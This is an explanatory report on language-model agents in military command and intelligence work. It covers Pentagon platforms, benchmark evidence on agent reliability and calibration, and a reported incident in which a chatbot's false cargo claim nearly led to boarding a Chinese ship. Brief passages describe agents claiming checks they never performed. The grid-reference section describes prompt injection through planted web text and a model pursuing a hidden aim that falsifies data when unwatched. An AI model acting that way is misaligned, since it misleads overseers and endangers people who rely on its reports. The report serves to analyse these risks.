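# Unreliable language-model agents in military command and intelligence work

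## How military staffs work and where language-model agents are used

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to carry out a task of several steps without a person prompting it at each one. Armed forces have begun to use such agents to sort intelligence, draft plans and reports, and present targeting options to commanders. The agents make mistakes even when no enemy interferes and nobody intends harm. They invent or omit facts, rely on old data, or report work they never did. The damage a mistake does depends partly on where in a headquarters' work it occurs.

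### What a staff does

A commander of several thousand troops cannot read every patrol report or work out every fuel requirement, so a staff of officers, enlisted specialists and civilians does this work. The US Army sorts its staffs into numbered sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and other functions. The intelligence section gathers information from patrols, drones, satellites and intercepted signals, and assesses what the enemy is doing and may do next. Planners turn a mission from higher headquarters into a plan, and the staff then writes the orders. Once the operation starts, the staff tracks progress through situation reports from the units, so that the commander learns early when events depart from the plan. Each section also keeps a staff estimate, a running judgement of what the operation demands in its field and whether the unit can meet those demands.

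Most staff work consists of reading and writing, which explains the appeal of language models. Most of it also relies on other people's reports, and staffs had to cope with confident, false ones long before software wrote any. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that American units in Vietnam exaggerated the number of enemy dead to please their superiors, while the Pentagon used that number as its measure of progress. General Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2 percent of American commanders considered it a good measure.

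The US Army teaches a seven-step planning method called the military decision-making process. Joint headquarters, which command forces from more than one service, follow the joint planning process, whose seven steps match the Army's almost one for one.

| | Army process | Joint process | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receipt of mission | Planning initiation | The staff gathers orders, maps and estimates, and divides up the time available |
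| 2 | Mission analysis | Mission analysis | The staff defines the problem: tasks, limits, enemy, terrain, assumptions, gaps in knowledge |
| 3 | Course of action development | Course of action development | Planners draw up several candidate ways to carry out the mission |
| 4 | Course of action analysis | Course of action analysis and wargaming | The staff plays each candidate through against likely enemy reactions |
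| 5 | Course of action comparison | Course of action comparison | The staff weighs the candidates against set criteria |
| 6 | Course of action approval | Course of action approval | The commander picks, changes or rejects a candidate |
| 7 | Orders production, dissemination and transition | Plan or order development | The staff writes the plan or order and hands it to those who will run the operation |

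The second step, mission analysis, is especially important because every later step takes its results as given. A planner who omits a constraint there can produce three courses of action that all violate it. The commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, also takes shape early. It is included in the order so that subordinates can improvise sensibly when the plan no longer fits.

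The two processes differ mainly in scale and pace. A brigade may complete all seven steps in a day or two, while a joint command planning a whole campaign takes far longer. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say an operational plan takes two years to write and is often obsolete by the time it is printed. They write for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in faster planning because it is developing planning agents for the Pentagon in a project called Thunderforge. But many officers want that speed too. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army who is more sceptical, accepts that a force has to decide faster than its opponent, but he worries that software that counts and compares will push out consideration of morale, leadership and chance, which no staff has ever quantified.

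### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. It composes an answer by doing this repeatedly. In a chatbot, a person asks a question, the model answers, and the person decides what, if anything, to do with the answer.

Adding tools, memory and a loop turns the model into an agent. Tools are other programs that the model's output can set off, such as a document search, a database query or an e-mail system. Memory is text that the surrounding software saves and feeds back to the model, such as the record of the task so far or notes from earlier tasks. The loop runs the model again after each step until the task ends. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) distinguishes chatbots, which answer questions, from agents, which act on instructions,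 for example by replying to e-mails or by collecting source material and drafting a report from it.

Suppose a logistics officer asks an agent to draft the staff estimate for Thursday's move and to state whether the brigade has enough fuel. The software adds a standing description of the agent's job and a list of its tools to this instruction, and sends the text to the model. The model first outputs a request, in a fixed format, to search the supply database for current fuel holdings. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text, and sends it all back to the model, which then requests the fuel consumption of each vehicle type and, in the next round, the length of the route. A search may return nothing, or return Monday's holdings on a Wednesday, but the loop continues until the model produces an output marked as final. The software saves the draft, and the officer reads a short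 message that the estimate is complete and that the agent has checked the figures against the database.

The model only had access to text about the fuel. If a clerk had not updated the database, nothing inside the loop would necessarily reveal it. The model wrote the closing message, like everything else, as a likely continuation of the record. The word "checked" can therefore appear even if no check took place, unless the software separately compares the message with the log of searches.

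### GenAI.mil and its office agents

American use of agents grew out of a policy that puts speed first. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out this policy in a memorandum of 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force and started seven "pace-setting projects", three of which bear directly on staff work. GenAI.mil makes commercial models available to some three million military and civilian personnel, Enterprise Agents covers office processes, and Agent Network covers battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it).

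Hegseth also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wanted "blockers" removed in several fields, including test and evaluation. He argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of systems that do not quite do what their users want.

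GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's Claude is not on the platform because the company insisted on contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused them. All three models on the platform are authorised at Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), plans to extend the platform to higher classification levels (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

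DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, counted 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June. Stanley (2026), in his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee, gave a figure of more than 1.2 million in May, and the CDAO (2026) gave more than 1.6 million in late June. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributes the latest figure to a top defence official.

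Michael's figure of 1.5 million people using AI "every day" was probably a count of people who had logged in to GenAI.mil at least once. Two weeks later, the CDAO gave a figure of 1.6 million for everyone who had ever used the platform, so Michael's could be a true daily count only if nearly all of them came back every day.

Agents reached these users in March 2026, when Google added Agent Designer to the platform. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), personnel can use it to build an agent by describing what they want in ordinary language, with little or no programming. In the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, officials suggest agents that write after-action reports, turn images into memos or analyse financial data, and say that a builder can share an agent with a team for immediate use. Breaking Defense reports that drafts of after-action reports and staff estimates are among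 the most popular products. A human is supposed to review each draft before submitting it.

Within five weeks users had built over 103,000 agents and run them in 1.1 million sessions (a session is one use of one agent by one person), or about eleven sessions per agent. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, most of the others must have had very little use, and many were probably experiments. The weekly rate of 180,000 sessions was less than one for every five people on the platform, so in April, at least, GenAI.mil was still mostly a chatbot service.

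The current number of agents is hard to establish. The figure was 103,000 in mid-April, but in May Stanley told the subcommittee that the platform had "deployed" over 60,000. The CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands" on 26 June, and days later Stanley gave the figure as "more than 100,000". Building an agent may be different from deploying one, which would explain the lower number in May, but officials did not define either word in these statements. The largest number, more than half a million custom agents, appears on Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated page that Google Public Sector sponsored. That number could be consistent with the CDAO's "hundreds of thousands". However, "more than 100,000" is the safer figure to use, because officials have repeated it and Google supplies the tool.

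### Maven and Agent Network

The Maven Smart System began in 2017 as Project Maven, in which engineers trained image-recognition models to flag objects of interest for analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Today it is a command-and-control platform that the government owns and the company Palantir develops. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the platform combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, and processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Stanley counted over 50,000 users in May, from deployed operators to the president.

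Maven has since spread well beyond targeting. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reported in September that Stanley had listed logistics, munitions stocks, simulation and budgeting among its newer uses, and had said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands under an agreement of 1 October, and Marines already use a Maven application to file situation reports, which they used to do by hand. Maven is therefore used in all four parts of staff work, which are intelligence, planning, orders and tracking.

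Maven also contains language models. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Terrill cites officials for more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and Stanley gives a total of more than 13,000 for the campaign. These figures all count output. They do not show what share of the targets were correct or separate the language model's contribution from that of image recognition, older databases and human analysts. An error in such a system may come from any of these four sources.

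Stanley's claims about speed need similar care. He told the subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and later that the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The second claim is at least about a specific activity, but it is unclear whether the seconds in the first include anyone checking the result.

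The Department of War launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, bringing agents to the same kind of work. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Officials say the network does not select or strike targets by itself, and they promise rigorous testing. Palantir supplies the foundation, and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supplies the software that coordinates the agents. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting.

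It is unclear how far this work has progressed. Hegseth's memorandum required a first demonstration of every pace-setting project by July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. The launch of Agent Network is therefore good evidence of the Pentagon's intentions, but weak evidence of what commanders now use.

Some descriptions of military AI blur these systems together. MeriTalk reported that Christina Dance, an industry adviser at the software company Workday, told an event in July that the department was using agents for paperwork and not "at the pointy end of the spear". That is a fair description of GenAI.mil but not of Agent Network, which the department had announced three weeks earlier. Army Cyber Command falls somewhere between the two. Its agents help to secure, defend and attack networks, and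 its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, decides task by task how much they may do alone. He said in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that humans check all of the agents' work for now.

The difference between office agents and targeting tools also affects how test results should be read. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 test in which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models are now old, and they had no documents to consult. An office agent that searches a policy library should invent less, but it can also fail in ways the test doesn't measure, such as finding the wrong document or skipping a step. A targeting tool adds classified data, inputs from image recognition, and a user with very little time. Its reliability would be hard to judge from either an agent's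 low error rate in drafting award citations or a model's bad score on a trivia test.

### Other armed forces

Much less information is public about other countries. Gallitelli writes that Russian and Ukrainian forces are racing to improve AI for targeting and battlefield analysis, which need not involve language models. The better-documented cases involve allies working alongside American systems. Stanley mentions a shared data environment that the United States, NATO and the European Union use to coordinate assistance and training for Ukraine, and a plan with US European Command to develop agents for decision-making there.

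The most concrete example comes from a vendor, Danti. During Trojan Footprint 26, a special operations exercise in Europe, an American team used Danti's agents to process unclassified satellite imagery, maritime data, signals and news, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform* (2026). Danti claims that its platform compares sources and marks uncertainty, and that it kept information moving to NATO allies throughout the exercise. If so, allied officers were already receiving material that an agent had helped prepare, whether or not their own forces had fielded one.

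## What it means for an agent to be unreliable

An agent is reliable if it performs acceptably every time a staff uses it, including when conditions change a little. Reliability differs from average accuracy, which is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose two agents each get 90 percent of a division's fuel estimates right. One fails only on units with a certain type of vehicle, because it misreads that vehicle's consumption table. The other fails on estimates that nobody can identify beforehand. The staff can work around the first agent's error by giving those units to a clerk, but it has to check everything the second agent produces.

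Perry (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify*, an Air Force officer's study of language models in military decisions, that many commanders prefer an 80 percent solution now to a perfect one that arrives too late. They use "80 percent solution" to mean a plan that is good enough in most respects. An agent with 80 percent accuracy, by contrast, produces acceptable work four times out of five, and the fifth product may be badly wrong while looking much like the others.

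Engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this definition does not yet fit agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure (an agent may reach the right answer by breaking a rule), which tasks an agent will meet, or under what conditions it will work. The paper therefore measures several aspects of an agent's behaviour separately.

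### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The same instruction can lead to different results because the software usually picks at random among the likely next pieces of text. Rounding differences in the computers' arithmetic can also change the results, even with that randomness switched off. One changed word early in a task can lead the agent to a different document and a different answer.

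To measure this variation, researchers run a task several times and report the chance that at least one run succeeds and the chance that all of them do. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses. The chance that all k runs succeed is pᵏ.

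An agent that succeeds in 90 percent of runs is nearly certain to succeed at least once in eight independent runs, because the chance that all eight fail is 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million. But the chance that all eight succeed is only 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the agent would need to succeed in 98.7 percent of single runs. The same multiplication applies to the steps within one long task.

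*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats an agent's chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts as an optimistic bound on what it can do, and its chance of succeeding every time as a pessimistic one. It criticises the many papers that report only the success rate of a single run. Which of the two measures matters depends on whether anyone can recognise a good result. A programmer can put eight versions of a program through an automatic test and keep one that passes. An intelligence officer with eight different summaries of the same reports has no such test, and would have to read the reports to choose between them. The chance of succeeding every time is therefore the more useful measure for most staff work.

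However, real runs are not independent. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 45 tasks of a kind that audit firms assign to junior staff. The agents had to check figures against a folder of documents and fill in a set form, which is close to much of the paperwork in a headquarters. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 69 percent of single runs and passed all eight runs on 20 of the tasks (44 percent). If it had had the same 69 percent chance on every task, it would have passed all eight runs on only about two. Its failures clustered on certain tasks, so a staff that keeps records can learn which tasks to check. Claude Fable 5.1 came within four points of Opus 5.5 on single runs but passed all eight runs on only 14 tasks.

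The average form from Opus 5.5 met 96 percent of the criteria, but a form failed if it missed even one. Such strict grading is reasonable for a report in which one wrong number can misdirect a convoy.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found that models can differ much more in how consistently they succeed than in their average accuracy. They ran 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, twenty times each, and checked the records afterwards for the right changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of single runs and Kimi-K3 in 57.4 percent, a gap of nine points. Claude succeeded in all twenty runs on 47.5 percent of tasks and Kimi on 17.6 percent, a gap of thirty points that a buyer comparing only average accuracy would miss. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded at least once on 89 percent of the tasks but every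 time on only 11 percent.

Three runs are enough to show unreliability in programming. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5 percent when one success in three attempts was enough and 77.1 percent when all three had to succeed. Scores in *SWE Atlas* (2026), another programming test, fell to between a half and a third on the same comparison.

### Four dimensions of reliability

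A staff needs more from an agent than repeated success under identical conditions. Rabanser and colleagues studied how aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries judge their systems, and used what they found to define twelve measures across four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | What the researchers measure | How they score it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and a similar cost | They run each task five times and compare the runs |
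| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | They divide accuracy under the change by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, three ways to compare confidence with results | They ask the agent for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violation could do | Another language model reads the record and grades it |

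The score for outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails at a task is predictable, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. In the results the researchers publish on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7 percent of the time but scores higher on outcome consistency than ten of the other fourteen agents.

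The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99 times and deletes a database the hundredth time would still have a high average.

They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA contains 165 open-ended questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Accuracy rose steadily on both over that period. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

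Reliability has risen more slowly than capability, but the size of the gap depends partly on how reliability is scored. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and every agent on the tracker already scores at least 0.84 for it, which leaves little room to improve. There is firmer evidence that a more accurate agent can be less reliable. One agent on the tracker has 52.8 percent accuracy and a reliability score of 0.73, while another has 27.6 percent accuracy and scores 0.76. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to solve a problem and do not always use the same one.

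Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but they point out that no current agent is near perfection on realistic tasks. We therefore can't assume that agents will become reliable simply because models improve. Their results only cover models up to mid-2026, but the audit forms support their findings for the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

In the robustness tests, most agents coped well when a tool timed out or a database returned its columns in a new order, but several did markedly worse when given a reworded instruction with the same meaning. The drop was larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. A customer-service agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading has limited effect, while a research agent on GAIA may start a completely different search. Intelligence work is probably more like GAIA in this respect. Two officers who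 ask for the same thing in different words may get different assessments, and neither would have reason to suspect that the wording was the cause.

### Calibration

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. An agent can have one without the other. If it gives 90 percent confidence to each of a hundred reports and ten of them are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated, but an officer still has to check all hundred to find the ten.

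The distinction between calibration and discrimination matters because a busy staff would like to check only the doubtful products. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had improved on τ-bench, but from a very low level. For most models on that benchmark, setting aside low-confidence answers worked no better than setting aside answers at random. On GAIA, discrimination had not improved, and in some of the newest models it had become worse. The vendor Danti's claim that its platform marks uncertainty for NATO users is therefore of little use without evidence that the marked statements are the ones that turn out to be wrong.

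The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence costs 0.81, and a right one costs 0.01, so lower is better. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.)

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used it to test 15 models on 200 four-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Someone who guesses every time and honestly states 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models at the time. The best two scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105, though one volunteer with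 a minute per question is a thin basis for comparing people with machines. The researchers stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but those were the two models at 0.103, so the difference between them was negligible. The five failures are better evidence that accuracy does not guarantee honest confidence.

Weak models can be far more overconfident. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that got only 16 to 29 percent of a hard ten-choice test right stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The researchers found a pattern in the models' internal activity that tracked fairly well whether an answer was right but was almost unrelated to the pattern that set the stated confidence. Using the first pattern to adjust the stated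 confidence improved calibration four- to sevenfold. A staff that uses a commercial model through an ordinary interface cannot make this correction because it lacks access to the model's internals.

### One wrong grid reference, four possible causes

All of these measurements concern agents that fail on their own. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* states that agents fail "even without adversaries". Bad output can also have other causes, and the output itself may not show which one is responsible.

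Suppose a patrol sees an enemy mortar at grid 4372 1856. The first four digits give its east-west position and the last four its north-south position, each to the nearest ten metres. That evening an agent compiles the intelligence report and puts the mortar at 4732 1856, which is 3.6 kilometres too far east.

The model may have swapped two digits while it composed the line. Such an error is unreliability as this section uses the term. The patrol's message still contains the right number, and another run would probably reproduce it correctly. Engineers can address the problem with ordinary software that copies coordinates straight from the message, so that the model never writes them out, and compares every grid reference with its source before release.

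An enemy could produce the same line by planting an instruction to alter mortar coordinates on a web page that the agent reads. Instructions and source material both reach the model as text, so it may follow an instruction written by the enemy. Even a model that never miscopied a digit would be open to this attack. The staff would have to restrict which sources reach the agent, keep untrusted text away from agents that can change reports, and find out how the enemy planted the instruction.

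Training may also have left the model with an aim that conflicts with its user's, such as preventing a strike, and the model may give a false location for that reason. Such errors would appear where they served the aim and might vanish during a test, so they would be hard to predict from an average error rate. Rabanser and colleagues do not measure this possibility, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. The remedy would be to withdraw the model, study how it behaves when nobody appears to be checking, and then retrain or replace it.

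Finally, the patrol itself may have written 4732, and the agent copied it correctly. Every run would then give the same wrong answer, even with a better model. Someone has to ask the patrol or find a second sighting, then correct the database.

Perry suggests that commanders should judge a model as they would a junior lieutenant, on character, competence and control. The comparison fits because a commander gives more training to a lieutenant who misreads maps and removes one who lies. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats stable behaviour, security and safety as separate things to test. A good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

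To find the cause of the wrong grid reference, an investigator needs the patrol's original message, which shows whether the data was wrong, and a log of everything the agent read and did, which may reveal planted text. Even with both records, a digit swapped by accident can look identical to one swapped for a purpose. Running the agent again is of limited help, because a repeated error does not rule out ordinary unreliability. The audit agents failed at some tasks repeatedly. Causes can also combine. If 4732 1856 lies in the middle of a lake, a competent clerk would have queried the patrol, and an agent that passes the number on adds its own failure to the bad data.

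Misdiagnosing an agent's error can leave its cause in place. If staff mistake the effect of text planted by the enemy for a copying error, they will correct the grid reference but leave the enemy's instruction where it can affect the next report.

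## Invented intelligence that enters military planning

Besides spoiling an operation that a staff is already planning, as a wrong grid reference can, false intelligence can start an operation that nobody would otherwise have considered. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

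### The Chinese ship

US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo. An analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot's answer drew on open sources and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications), and stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst had AI rewrite this answer in the format of a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the officials who received the report treated it as regular intelligence.

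The military began to plan an interception. Two of CNN's four sources described armed personnel getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and called off the boarding. CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that there is too little public evidence to tell whether a boarding would have led to a clash with China.

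The account rests entirely on four people whom CNN did not name. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii answered CNN's questions. A defence official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports and that the department remains committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but their letter cites the press coverage, so it does not independently confirm the account.

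Nobody has published the ship's name, the exact date or the real cargo. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says it is unclear which checks, if any, the report went through before it circulated. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and accounts differ on how it got the secret material. According to The Indian Express, the analyst fed in both the classified and the open information. Most other accounts say the chatbot itself combined open sources with intercepts in government databases. Any chatbot could have used material the analyst supplied, although pasting secret intercepts into a commercial one would be a serious breach of security. To get the intercepts itself, the chatbot would have needed access to classified databases, which would make it closer to an agent.

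The accounts also leave unclear what kind of mistake the model made. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the chatbot made up its conclusion, while most others say it misidentified the cargo. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps. The model could have added unlisted centrifuge parts. It could have mistaken ordinary pumps for enrichment equipment, since enrichment plants use pumps too. Or it could have confused the company receiving the pumps with a similarly named one in an intercept. All of these are hallucinations, meaning statements that a model presents as fact but that neither its sources nor the world supports. They need different checks, however. Simple software can compare a claimed item with the manifest, but an engineer has to judge what a pump is for, and an analyst who knows the trade has to tell the two companies apart.

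People have made the same mistake without software. In 1993 American officials claimed that another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. The 2026 case is therefore only weak evidence that AI makes false cargo reports more common, though it is better evidence that AI makes them quicker to produce. One of CNN's sources likewise said that AI lets people get to a bad idea faster.

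### What an agent would change

The analyst was using a chatbot, and people made every decision between the first question and the order to prepare a boarding. The analyst read the answer, believed it, asked for a report and sent it. An agent with a database search and a messaging tool could make the same claim, write the report and send it after a single instruction, such as "report any cargo linked to Iran's nuclear programme". The analyst might then first see the claim in a finished report, or only after the agent had sent it.

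Agents would also make far more queries. The analyst asked about one ship, while the Pentagon's new Agent Network scans intelligence systems continuously. An agent that screened 2,000 innocent ships' manifests a day and correctly cleared 99.9 percent of them would still raise two false alarms a day, or more than 700 a year. If there were one real nuclear shipment a year, almost every alarm would be false.

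An official who doubted the nuclear claim could use the agent's log to trace it to the manifest entry, but only if the log stayed attached to the report and the official had permission to read it.

### Why models guess, and how often

Language models guess partly because a specific, confident answer is often a more likely continuation of the text than an admission of ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests make this worse. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so developers who tune models to these tests end up with models that guess.

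The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the average gain from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 80 percent confident scores better on average by abstaining. A military staff would want a very high threshold for a claim that could send armed troops onto a Chinese ship. There is no reason to expect a commercial chatbot to apply one unless someone has built it in.

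The wording of the question also affects the answer, because the model continues the text it is given. The United States was at war with Iran over its nuclear programme, so a question about suspicious cargo in the region already suggested a nuclear answer. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton study which found that chatbots' agreeable manner entrenches users' existing beliefs. This may have contributed to the ship case, but nobody outside the military has seen what the analyst typed.

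Models invent much less when they are given documents to work from, which the HalluLens test did not provide. The software company Vectara runs a *Hallucination Leaderboard*, on which models summarise articles using only the facts in them and another model checks for unsupported statements. After Vectara moved to longer and harder articles in late 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, put an unsupported statement into 3.3 percent of its summaries. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, which were far more capable, all exceeded 10 percent.

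If errors are independent, an analyst who has twenty documents summarised in a day at the lower rate of 3.3 percent has about an even chance of getting at least one summary that contains an unsupported statement. At 10 percent, the chance is 88 percent. Many of these statements will be harmless, and some may be true, since the test counts anything the article does not support.

The models in Vectara's 2025 results are now old, and newer ones probably do better, but good figures are scarce. The audit test by Huang and colleagues does not provide one, because it counts missing entries along with wrong ones. Neither summaries nor audit forms closely resemble the ship case. There, the chatbot had to infer the cargo's purpose from several sources, because the manifest presumably did not state that it was for a nuclear weapon. A model that summarises one article accurately can still fail at that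 kind of inference.

### From a guess to an official report

American intelligence agencies already have rules meant to keep analysts from presenting guesses as findings. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives, and separate information from their own assumptions and judgements. It also defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent. Analysts must state their confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence, separately from likelihood. An analyst might think a cargo is likely to be nuclear but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one ambiguous line in a manifest.

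Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), also requires citations, so that readers can find the material behind each important claim. Both directives apply to analytic products. It is unclear whether the ship report was one, or whether the command treated it as raw reporting, which passes on information without assessing it.

The uncertainty can disappear before anyone writes a report. A chatbot may first say that some of the listed items could have a nuclear use. When the user asks a follow-up question or requests a shorter version, the chatbot may change "could have" to "have" and base its next answer on that wording. By then, the text no longer contains the alternative explanations that analysts should give under Directive 203. If the chatbot states the conclusion without qualification from the start, as it may have done here, the analyst has no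 stated uncertainty to carry into the report.

The official format makes the claim more credible without adding evidence. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the standard report as a document that military decision-makers habitually treat as reliable. They have good reason to, because such a report used to mean that a trained person had worked through the evidence. CHIP's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026), a Polish commentary, calls the move from chatbot output to official report a laundering of authority. People know to be wary when they are looking at a chatbot window, but whoever receives the report sees only what appears to be an analyst's normal work.

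Models can also imitate compliance with the rules. Many declassified intelligence assessments are public, and a model asked to write in their style can add "we assess with high confidence" because such assessments often use the phrase, even if nobody has estimated anything. A supervisor who checks for the right terms would still find them. It is unknown whether the ship report contained such phrases, but any staff that uses a model to format its reports runs this risk. As a simple precaution, the analyst can write the likelihood and confidence statements before the model formats the rest, then compare them with those in the finished report.

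Too much precision can also hide uncertainty. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) recalls that Barack Obama's advisers disagreed in 2011 about whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, although they had seen largely the same intelligence. She imagines an AI system merging their views into a probability of 63.7 percent. Obama would have received a precise number without seeing that his advisers disagreed or which assumptions they disagreed about.

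Once the report circulates, its readers have the conclusion but not the manifest, the analyst's question or the chatbot's full answer. Officials found the error in the ship case only when they checked the evidence behind the report. The three senators want strong tradecraft standards to ensure that no intelligence product contains AI-generated errors. No standard can guarantee that, but a note stating where a model had been used would at least have given readers a reason to check earlier.

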